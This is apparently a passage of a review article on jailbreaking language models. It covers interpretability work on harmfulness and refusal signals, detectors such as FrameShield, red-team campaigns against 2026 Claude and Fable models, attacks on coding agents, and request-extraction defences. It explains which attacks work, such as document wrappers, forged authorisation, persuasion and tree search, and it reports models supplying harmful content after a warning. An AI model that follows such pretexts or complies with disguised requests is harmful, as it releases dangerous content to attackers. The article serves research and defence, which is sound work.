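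It is also unclear whether the introductions affected the models themselves. The companies that offer these models run separate filters, which can stop a response or pass the request to another model. In the main experiment, these filters accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by models whose weights are not public. On the 50 vulnerabilities, they accounted for 43 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44 refusals without an introduction. The student's story may therefore have changed what OpenAI's filter let through, while the model would have attempted the tasks either way.

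## Measurements inside the model

Even without a separate filter, a model may give a harmful answer either because it failed to detect that the request was harmful or because it detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers who can run a copy of the model can try to determine which happened by examining its internal calculations. Most of this work uses small open-weight models because companies rarely let outsiders examine the internals of their largest ones.

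### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists, called *activations*, pass through a stack of *layers*, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect everything in the prompt. The output of the last layer determines the next token.

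To look for a trace of harmfulness, researchers can collect activations for many harmful and many harmless prompts at the same layer, average each group and subtract:

v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Researchers call v a *direction*. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. A new prompt at (4, 7) would look harmful because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1, and the 7 would not matter. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns from examples which combination of those numbers best separates two groups.

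If a probe works, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A probe might detect from the activations whether the crane form has a letterhead, even if the letterhead has no effect on the answer. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the answer changes. They call adding a direction *steering* and removing it *ablation*.

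These experiments need controls, because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attempt to bring back refusals in two jailbroken models by restoring their harmfulness direction. This worked 34 and 17 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size, but the random change alone produced a third to a half of the effect. Replacing the whole activation brought back refusals every time, but it did so even when the replacement came from a harmless prompt, so this result is not strong evidence about harmfulness.

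### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Researchers often assumed that the same direction represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that chat software adds after the instruction. They had noticed that models refused far less often without those markers.

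The test instructions were plainly worded and included harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for these mistakes clustered by content, so the harmful instructions it answered resembled the harmful ones it refused. At the end of the whole prompt, the activations clustered by whether the model answered or refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

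Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish their effects. They asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers concluded that the refusal direction doesn't change how the model judges harm.

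The evidence about the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the evidence about the refusal direction. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question of whether a request is harmful, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to produce words of refusal directly. If so, it would have pushed the model towards "No" whether or not the model classified the request as harmful. In an example from the conference slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a request about a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This supports the researchers' explanation, because it is hard to believe that adding the refusal direction made the model classify the request as harmless.

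The refusal signal was weak overall in jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong in some of them. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. So at least for persuasion, the model often answered even though its activations contained enough information to identify the harm. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, where the two signals are closely linked in early layers but separate in later ones.

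### Requests disguised as code

A document wrapper that works by hiding the request should weaken the harmfulness signal. One that works by making the request look authorised, or by giving the model something to complete, could weaken only the refusal signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during successful jailbreaks. The attacks included disguising the request as code, giving the model a persona, and using a language model to reword the request repeatedly. The table describes the signals at layer 27 of 32.

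| Prompt | Harmfulness, reading the prompt | Refusal, reading the prompt | Both signals, writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak | Weak |

While the model read the prompt, the code disguise made a harmful request look much like a harmless one, as the hiding explanation predicts. The persona left the harm recognisable, but the model still answered. So no single explanation covers all jailbreaks, and the same may be true of document wrappers. None of the three attacks imitated a research paper, a legal notice or a form, and the Llama 2 readings in *Paper Summary Attack* did not settle which explanation applies to research papers.

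The recognition signal partly returned as the model wrote its answer, even for the code attack. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising what it is writing only when it is too late to stop. But they found the direction used to measure this signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so the signal might only reflect the text's subject. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signals peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

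The reworded requests don't fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal. The model complied with them even though their refusal signal was strong, so a high value along this direction is not enough to cause a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate the two signals together on harmful requests, in both the prompt and the answer. This reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could have helped by themselves, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the missing link between the signals had caused the failures.

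### More than one refusal direction

A single direction may also be too simple to describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task beyond its abilities. Each set gave its own direction in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

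Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. It refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so steering did little to help it tell the two apart. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details.

Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. It sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that lacked necessary information or asked for unsupported tasks. A model could therefore still respond to a blank form by asking for more information, through a partly separate mechanism, even if the form had weakened its safety refusals. Joad and colleagues did not test forms, and they estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, so the exact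 similarities are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Whether probes read content or form

All these measurements depend on the harmfulness direction tracking harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes that seem to detect harm can mostly be detecting wording. They trained probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary prompts from another. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but much less accurate on other datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on the harmful requests in AdvBench.

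The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes classified most of them correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases also did well on the original datasets, with 84% to 100% accuracy, so the probes could have done well on them without detecting harm.

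The models may still have information about harm. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples most easily, and these examples differed in phrasing as well as in danger. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing might do much better. Zhao and colleagues' groups of mistakes provide a partial check on whether a direction tracks wording instead of harm. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words. A direction that tracked only such words should have placed these requests with the harmful ones, but the direction Zhao and colleagues found did not.

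The result is a larger problem for the code attack. Chua and colleagues derived their harmfulness direction from AdvBench requests and ordinary chat prompts. A request disguised as code resembles neither, so its weak signal could mean that the model missed the harm or only that the prompt doesn't look like an AdvBench request. Putting a harmless request in the same code would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model recognised any harm, the signal should still be stronger for the harmful request.

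Style can also affect a model's internal record of who wrote a passage. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes on identical text labelled as coming from different sources, such as a user or a tool, and found that the style of a new passage outweighed its label. This fits Rahman and Kim's conclusion that GPT-4o mistook planted text for part of its task. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted these probes for a test in which attacks and harmless text followed the same templates. The scores for two models ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some signal remained, but it was far from reliable.

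### Attention to poems

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* examines *attention* in Qwen3-14B. Attention determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token when it writes a new one. The study tested the model on 1,197 harmful prompts in prose and 1,200 poems derived from the same collection. The attack success rate was 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse.

The researchers summarised the model's attention to each prompt in 72 numbers. These recorded how strongly it attended to six types of words and punctuation, in four groups of layers, at three stages of the first 50 tokens of its answer. A probe using these numbers distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Separate probes predicted whether the answer would be unsafe, with 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for poems. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53% of the poems, so attention predicted the outcome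 only weakly.

The researchers conclude that poems don't work by preventing the model from recognising the format. That is probably right, but recognising a poem is easy. Punctuation was among the strongest clues, and a program with no understanding of poetry could use it. The probes for unsafe answers also can't show whether the model recognised harm, since every prompt was harmful and the probes predicted only what the model did next. The study didn't examine the activations that Zhao and colleagues used, so it could have missed the harmfulness signal.

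The paper's experiments on wording give better evidence of why the poems worked. In the seven cases where adding rhyme to a refused prose prompt led to an unsafe answer, the researchers attribute the change to rhyming synonyms replacing alarming words. Moving explicit terms from the prose into the poems changed whether the answers were safe, but substituting fairly neutral terms did not. Ding and colleagues' misspellings had a similar effect on Llama 2.

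### Splitting goal from framing

Farzam and colleagues tried to use an AI model's activations to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. In their decision model, framing changes only the weight of each consideration, so a detector that could isolate the framing might flag attempts to manipulate those weights.

The researchers built GoalFrameBench from existing jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote each one up to ten times with the same goal in new framings, and up to ten times with the same framing and new goals. This produced 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Adding the goals as plain requests brought the total to 6,269, from which the researchers formed 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 pairs with the same framing.

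They then trained a small network called ReDAct, which takes an activation from an unchanged language model and produces two shorter lists of numbers, one for goal and one for framing. The training is *contrastive*, meaning that it makes matching pairs more similar and other pairs less similar. A request for crane instructions in a film script and the same request in a novel should have similar goal lists. A crane request and a boat request in the same film script should have similar framing lists. For each pair, the training tries to reduce

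loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, each s⁻ is the similarity to a prompt that doesn't match, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. If the matching similarity is 0.8 and the only other one is 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the two values are reversed, it rises to 2.13, and the network adjusts to bring it down.

With this rule alone, both lists could mix goal and framing, or lose other information. The researchers therefore added two penalties, one for overlap between the lists and one for cases where a decoder could not reconstruct the original activation from them. They allowed some overlap because not every goal fits every framing.

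The lists only partly separated goal from framing. Farzam and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each list was associated with goal and with framing, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama 3 8B, the goal list scored 0.37 for goal and 0.18 for framing. The framing list scored 0.22 for framing and 0.18 for goal, so it contained almost as much information about what the prompt asked for as about how it was presented. The results for Mistral 7B are inconsistent. Its framing list scored 0.23 for framing and 0.19 for goal in the main text, but 0.25 and 0.26 in the appendix, which would mean no separation.

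In Llama 2 7B, goal and framing were most strongly associated with their lists at different layers. The researchers suggest that models process the two along distinct pathways, but present this as a subject for further research. The association alone can't show that the model uses either signal when deciding whether to refuse, and the researchers report no experiment that changes either signal and measures the effect on refusals.

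### The FrameShield score

FrameShield is the detector built on ReDAct. It uses the framing list to measure how unusual a prompt's presentation is:

1. Collect the framing lists of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and calculate their average and how they vary around it.
2. Subtract that average from the framing list of a new prompt. Rescale the result so that harmless prompts have the same spread in every direction.
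3. Drop the directions that account for 80% of the variation among harmless prompts.
4. Square the remaining numbers and add them up to get the anomaly score.
5. Flag the prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile, a level that only about 5% of harmless prompts should exceed.

Suppose each framing list had three numbers, with variances of 8, 1 and 1 among harmless prompts. The first number accounts for 80% of the variation, so FrameShield drops it. A prompt that differs from the average by (6, 1, 1) then scores 1² + 1² = 2, and one that differs by (0, 3, 0) scores 3² = 9. With two numbers left and normally distributed data, the threshold would be about 6, so FrameShield flags only the second prompt, although it is closer to the average. FrameShield ignores the most common kinds of difference among harmless prompts, however large, and flags large differences of less common kinds.

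One version, FrameShield-Last, uses the model's final layer. The other, FrameShield-Crit, uses the layer in the second half of the model that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. Farzam and colleagues compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for toxic and jailbreak-related concepts in a model's activations. The table shows accuracy on GoalFrameBench. The last column shows FrameShield-Crit's accuracy on goal categories missing from its reference prompts.

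| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit | FrameShield-Crit, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
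| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

FrameShield-Crit beat JBShield on every model, though only by 0.01 on Llama 3 8B. It had an advantage, because ReDAct had learned from prompts in the same collection. Its highest accuracy, 0.94 on Qwen2.5 7B, fell to 0.65 on new categories of goal. Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalise to new goals because it relies on framing, but this drop suggests that on this model it relied partly on the goal. That is possible because the framing lists contain so much information about the goal. On three models, however, accuracy was higher for the new goals.

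The 0.58 accuracy of FrameShield-Last on Llama 2 7B is worse than it appears. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.70, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of jailbreaks caught. The two figures imply that only about 9% of all test prompts were harmless ones that FrameShield-Last correctly left unflagged. If half of the test prompts were harmless, it wrongly flagged about four in five of them, far more than the 5% its threshold should allow.

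### Documents that look ordinary

Farzam and colleagues print no examples that imitate professional documents, and their full collection is not public, so the results provide no direct evidence of how well FrameShield detects document wrappers.

FrameShield will probably struggle with fake professional documents, because it flags unusual framing and a good imitation looks like the real thing. If the reference prompts include plenty of genuine workshop forms, a convincing fake form should get a low score. If they include none, the fake may get a high score, but so will the genuine forms. Adding more forms to the reference set would reduce false alarms but make the fakes harder to catch.

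Even a perfect separation of goal and framing would not solve this. Suppose two copies of the same form differ only in whether they ask for the crane or the boat. A score that depended only on framing would be the same for both, so FrameShield would have to flag both or neither. GoalFrameBench contains many pairs like this, because the researchers made harmless prompts by putting harmless goals into jailbreak prompts. To classify both prompts in a pair correctly, FrameShield must use either goal information left in the framing list or small changes that GPT-4.1 made to the framing when it swapped the goals. The imperfect separation may therefore help the detector.

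ReDAct's goal list seems a more natural basis for detecting an embedded request, but FrameShield doesn't use it. A researcher could test the goal list by training a probe on the lists from plain crane and boat requests, then running the probe on both requests inside genuine and imitated forms. If the probe still told the two requests apart, the activations would contain a usable record of the request despite the document around it. To show that the model relies on that record, the researcher would have to change only the goal signal and see whether the model started or stopped refusing.

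## Red-team campaigns against 2026 models

Outsiders can't read the activations of the largest commercial models, so public evidence about them comes mostly from sending them attacks and judging the replies. In a *red-team campaign*, testers play the attacker and do this on a large scale. One 2026 campaign compared fixed templates with requests that an AI model had rewritten to be persuasive. Another recorded which pretexts failed.

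### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, all from Anthropic. The study comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. Uncensored open-weight models wrote the attacks, which were of four kinds:

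- Fixed templates changed every request in the same way. The six templates were Base64, a character cipher, splitting the request into pieces, adding examples of compliance, a role-play persona and an encyclopaedia-article format.
- One-shot persuasion rewrote each request once, using a strategy such as an appeal to authority, role play or a hypothetical case. The attacker never saw the reply.
- Iterative rewriting let the attacker read each refusal and try again, for up to 12 rounds.
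- Tree search wrote several versions of a request, dropped the least promising and developed the others, for up to three rounds.

A scoring model flagged apparent successes while the attacks ran. Five judge models from five companies then evaluated every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a success only if at least four of them classified it as harmful. For iterative rewriting on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged replies.

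| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The figures for iterative rewriting are only a rough guide because they cover just 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. The work per attempt also varies by row, since a persuasion attempt uses one prompt while a single tree search can use many.

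### How little the templates achieved

The encyclopaedia article is the only one of the six templates that resembles a professional document, and the study does not report its results separately. The study ran each template on all 7,826 requests, and the six together produced 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if all of these came from the encyclopaedia template, its success rate would be only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

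The same calculation gives a fairer comparison between static and adaptive attacks. An attacker who tried all six static templates on every request would have succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, while adaptive tree search succeeded on 8.5%.

Franco concludes that safety training has largely fixed these well-known vulnerabilities, which seems right for these six templates. The results are weaker evidence about documents in general because, as far as the study describes them, none of the templates gives the model an unfinished document, as the most effective wrappers in earlier experiments did. The study also reports no results for plain requests, so it can't show whether a famous jailbreak template now makes a model refuse more often than it would if asked plainly.

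### Blank replies

The three models differed greatly in how often they returned any text at all. Across persuasion and tree search, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. A blank reply can't contain harmful content, so it always counts as a failed attack. If a model returned nothing half the time, its attack success rate could be half that of another model even though both were equally easy to break whenever they replied. Franco therefore also calculated the rates for only those attempts that drew a reply:

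| Attack and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears. The two sets of rates imply that Fable 5 replied to about 52% of tree-search attempts and Opus 4.8 to about 84%. Blank replies can't explain the differences under persuasion. Among attempts that got a reply, persuasion was still almost 14 times as successful on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

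The rate over all attempts is the better measure of how much harmful content gets out, because a blank reply is as safe as a refusal. The replies-only rate is more informative about how each model responds to an attack, but it compares the models on different requests, because each left different ones blank. If Fable 5 returned nothing for the most dangerous requests, the ones it replied to were milder than those Opus 4.8 replied to. Comparing the models only on requests to which all three replied would be better.

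It is also unclear what produced the blanks. Franco treats them as refusals by the model and notes that the study does not cover a finished product's filters, system prompts and monitoring. But the attacks went through a standard API, where some filtering may have been active. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the public model has extra safeguards that block some work in cybersecurity and biology, including some harmless work. These safeguards target the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's did.

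If these safeguards were running, they could account for some of the blanks and help explain why the cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 but 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. In CyberDualEval, separate filters produced nearly all the refusals attributed to commercial models.

### Persuasion and professional pretexts

One-shot persuasion is the part of the study closest to a professional pretext, but it covers much more than document formats. It includes requests framed as hypotheticals and requests that invoke a doctor's authority. The study does not report separate rates for these strategies.

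Franco suggests that Fable 5.1 is susceptible to plausible professional framings, such as a researcher studying coercion or a compliance team modelling fraud. The results by subject are consistent with this. On requests about criminal and economic harm, persuasion succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for tree search and 0.5% for persuasion on Fable 5. But these results compare goals rather than framings, so Fable 5.1 might treat fraud as less dangerous than other subjects and help with it under almost any pretext.

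The study quotes the openings of five harmful replies from Opus 4.8, some of which adopt a pretext such as security training or authorised testing. Franco infers that the reframing alone caused these failures and that none of the requests would have succeeded if stated plainly. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test plain requests, and plain questions had often succeeded on the older models that Kim and colleagues tested.

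Repeating the attack may help less than the rates suggest. If every request had the same independent 7.6% chance of success, an attacker who rewrote it ten times would succeed about 55% of the time. Tree search makes repeated tries with feedback, yet it succeeded on only 8.75% of requests against Fable 5.1, and about half of its successes came in the first round. The model's failures therefore seem to be concentrated in certain requests, with further rewriting achieving little on the rest. (The study's text calls persuasion the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but its own figures put tree search slightly ahead.)

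Franco also read a small sample of persuasion successes on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark, then supplied the content anyway. In one, the model called the request emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognize". A check against Hu and colleagues' list of refusal phrases could have counted such a reply as a refusal. Its harm is debatable because the tactics listed could help a victim, but the reply still contains the content requested.

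### Judges and attackers

Of the five judges, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four labeled between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. A four-vote rule therefore usually required all four of the others to agree.

The ranking of the models depends on how many of the five votes are required to count an attack as successful. With persuasion and tree search combined, the success rates under the four-vote rule were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. If one vote were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the most vulnerable at 10.39%, slightly above Fable 5.1 at 9.91%. If all five were required, the rates would be 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most resistant under every rule.

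A more serious problem affects every comparison with Fable 5.1. Franco tested it some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, so some of the rise in persuasion from 0.42% to 7.63% may reflect better attacks. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped all the attacks about equally, whereas the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was far larger for persuasion. That assumption is doubtful because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on one piece of writing, while tree search can discard a weak prompt and try another. A better attacker could easily matter more for persuasion. Franco also reports a replies-only gap of zero for tree search, although the study's table gives 9.74% and 12.07%.

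Franco also makes a better argument, which is that a stronger attacker can't explain why the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. But a stricter scoring model could explain it, because the judges saw only what the scorer flagged. The scorer also changed for the Fable 5.1 test, and the judges confirmed 93.8% of what the new one flagged, compared with 59.9% of what was flagged for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases and missed others.

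Franco has not run Fable 5 against the newer attacker, a test that would settle much of this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because the same attacker model wrote the prompts for both. Persuasion succeeded about seven times as often on Opus 4.8, or about four times as often counting only replies, so models seem to differ in how well they resist it.

### Pretexts that failed on AI agents

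Studies of jailbreaks usually publish only the prompts that worked, which makes it hard to learn which pretexts fail. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for weaknesses in other agents and record its failed attacks. Before each attack, the agent had to write down why it should work and what observation would refute that explanation.

The targets were Claude Code and Codex, tools that let a model edit files and run commands. The models inside them were MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results don't describe Claude or GPT. With three models, two tools and three test environments, there were 18 combinations, for which Mao and colleagues list a total of 269 rejected framings. These are some of the typical ones:

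| Target | Rejected framing | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Codex | Fabricated administrative paperwork | The agent flagged it or did not act on it |
| DeepSeek in Claude Code | Forged messages from a trusted sender, or forged records of consent | A claim about a past decision did not override the user's current instruction |
| Kimi in Codex | Fabricated approval tokens | The agent checked where the approval came from and what the request was for |
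| MiniMax in Claude Code | A role or authority that supposedly permitted openly harmful code | The agent refused the content whatever the framing |
| Kimi in Codex | A request hidden in a story | The attack failed, or worked for a different reason |

Mao and colleagues see a common pattern in these failures. A framing works if it gives the agent something to resolve, such as a step to finish or a field to copy out, but not if it only contains a claim, such as that permission exists. This closely matches the completion explanation for document wrappers, under which the empty box on the crane form should matter more than the ministry's name.

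Yet claimed authorisation was the most common type of weakness confirmed in the search. It accounted for 29 of the 117 weaknesses and appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations. On Kimi in Codex, an attack that invoked administrative policy worked in 12 of the 19 new cases where the researchers used it. But claimed authorisation also had the highest share of contrary observations, at 20.1%, against 7.0% for splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. So official-looking claims seem to work only some of the time, and fabricated paperwork that failed on DeepSeek might work on another model.

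Mao and colleagues don't report how often the attacking agent tried each rejected framing, so each one may have failed many times or only a few. Some framings were also rejected even though the target did the harmful thing, because it did so for a different reason than the agent had predicted.

The same experiments show that fixed attacks still work on some 2026 systems. Mao and colleagues replayed the attacks published with each test environment, which succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, compared with 47.0% for attacks based on the newly found weaknesses. The published attacks were written for specific tasks, unlike the general templates that failed on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The target models were also different.

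Mao and colleagues also tested an adapted version of ReNeLLM, Ding and colleagues' attack that nests a request in unfinished code, tables or stories. In the environment where users ask for harmful actions directly, it succeeded 48% of the time in Claude Code and 43% in Codex. The environment's own messages, which spread the harmful task over several turns, succeeded more often, at 65% and 55%. However, ReNeLLM had only one try per task in this test, fewer than it had for its highest published rates.

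### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without production filters, Astra resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, both on a fixed set of prompts and against attackers that adapted over several turns. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Attacker models wrote the system card's fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the prompts make older models look worse than they would on fresh attacks. To check whether Astra's improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The card describes the prompts by subject and attacker but not by framing, so readers can't tell whether professional pretexts worked better or worse than others.

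By December 2025, well-known jailbreaks had become too easy to be a useful test. For GPT-5.2's system card, OpenAI removed prompts that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, handled safely, because the full set was "highly saturated". On the harder prompts that remained, one of the two GPT-5.2 models did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed this partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline in how the model handled requests about illicit activity.

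Anthropic's card comes closer to separating professional claims from other attacks. It covers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

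Franco found roughly the same pattern, with Fable 5.1 much weaker than Fable 5 against one persuasive message and only moderately weaker against tree search. Anthropic used different tests, so the agreement makes it less likely that the new attacker model explains the whole change. The match is loose, though, because a single harmful request need not be persuasive and Franco did not test Opus 5. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but a model can meet that standard and still give harmful answers to individual requests.

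### Changes since the earlier attack papers

The well-known templates from 2023 now almost never work on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But an earlier Anthropic model, Claude v1.3, had already refused every prompt that used the encyclopaedia format.

Franco did not rerun the more successful attacks, which used unfinished code or defence papers and had worked on earlier Claude models, so the study can't show whether Anthropic has fixed those weaknesses. GPT-5.2, another developer's model, nearly always failed when the harmful data fitted a genuine task, which suggests caution.

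Resistance to document wrappers still varies between models, and a newer version can be less resistant than the one before, as with Fable 5.1 and one of the GPT-5.2 models. A developer that has tested one version therefore needs to test the next one too.

The biggest change is how easily an attacker can tailor a request. Most earlier wrappers placed many different requests in a few standard documents, whereas an attacker model can now write a new pretext for each request. It could also write a new report or form each time, with a gap that suits the request. Franco's attacker models were free to do this during iterative rewriting and tree search, but the study doesn't report how often they did or whether it worked.

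## Defences that judge the request apart from its document

If an attacker can write a new report or form for every request, a list of suspicious documents won't stop the attack. FrameShield scored how a prompt was presented, but several other defences try to extract the embedded request and judge it without the document. Most of them then decide what to do with the whole prompt.

Suppose the workshop form described earlier is sent to a model that must never explain how to fold a paper crane. Box 2 names the crane, box 5 gives the paper size, and box 12, for the folding steps, is blank. A recovery model reads the form and writes "How do you fold a paper crane?" A judge model receives only that question and classifies it as prohibited. The system can then reject the form or complete everything except box 12.

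The recovery model might fail to extract the harmful request. It could return "Help complete a workshop form", which is an accurate summary of what the user wants and which any judge would allow.

The request might also be spread over several parts. Suppose box 2 contains only an item number, an appendix matches that number to the crane, and box 12 is labelled "steps". No single passage contains a prohibited request, so the recovery model has to assemble the request before anyone can judge it.

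Requests whose meaning depends on the document are the hardest to judge this way. A museum's form might ask for the folds to be described so that staff can recognise cranes and unfold them. Reducing the form to "How do you fold a paper crane?" removes the reason that might justify an answer. Removing the document can also hide a harmful request. "What comes after step 4?" looks harmless without the context that steps 1 to 4 make the body of a crane.

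Two methods from 2024 extract the request from its document at different stages. One, *intention analysis*, has the model first state what the user wants, then answer based on that statement and its safety rules. It seems best suited to a model that recognises a harmful request but completes it anyway, as GPT-4 often did with unfinished code.

*Back-translation* starts after the original model has answered. A model infers, from that answer alone, which question would have produced it. The original model then receives the inferred question, and if it refuses, so does the system. Because the inference doesn't use the document, a list of crane folds should lead to a question about cranes whether the request was written as a form or a poem. But if the answer calls the crane "the parcel" throughout, the inferred question may be a harmless one about parcels.

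### The core request beside the full prompt

CCFC, a 2025 defence by Hu and colleagues, uses both the request recovered from the document and the document itself. A language model sees a few disguised requests paired with plain versions, then reduces the new prompt to a one-line core request. The target model answers twice, once given only the core request and once given the full prompt with the core request before and after it. The second arrangement is intended to disrupt attacks that depend on a particular structure.

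If either answer is a refusal, or a safety check finds either one harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the answer to the longer version, so a harmless form keeps details such as its paper size.

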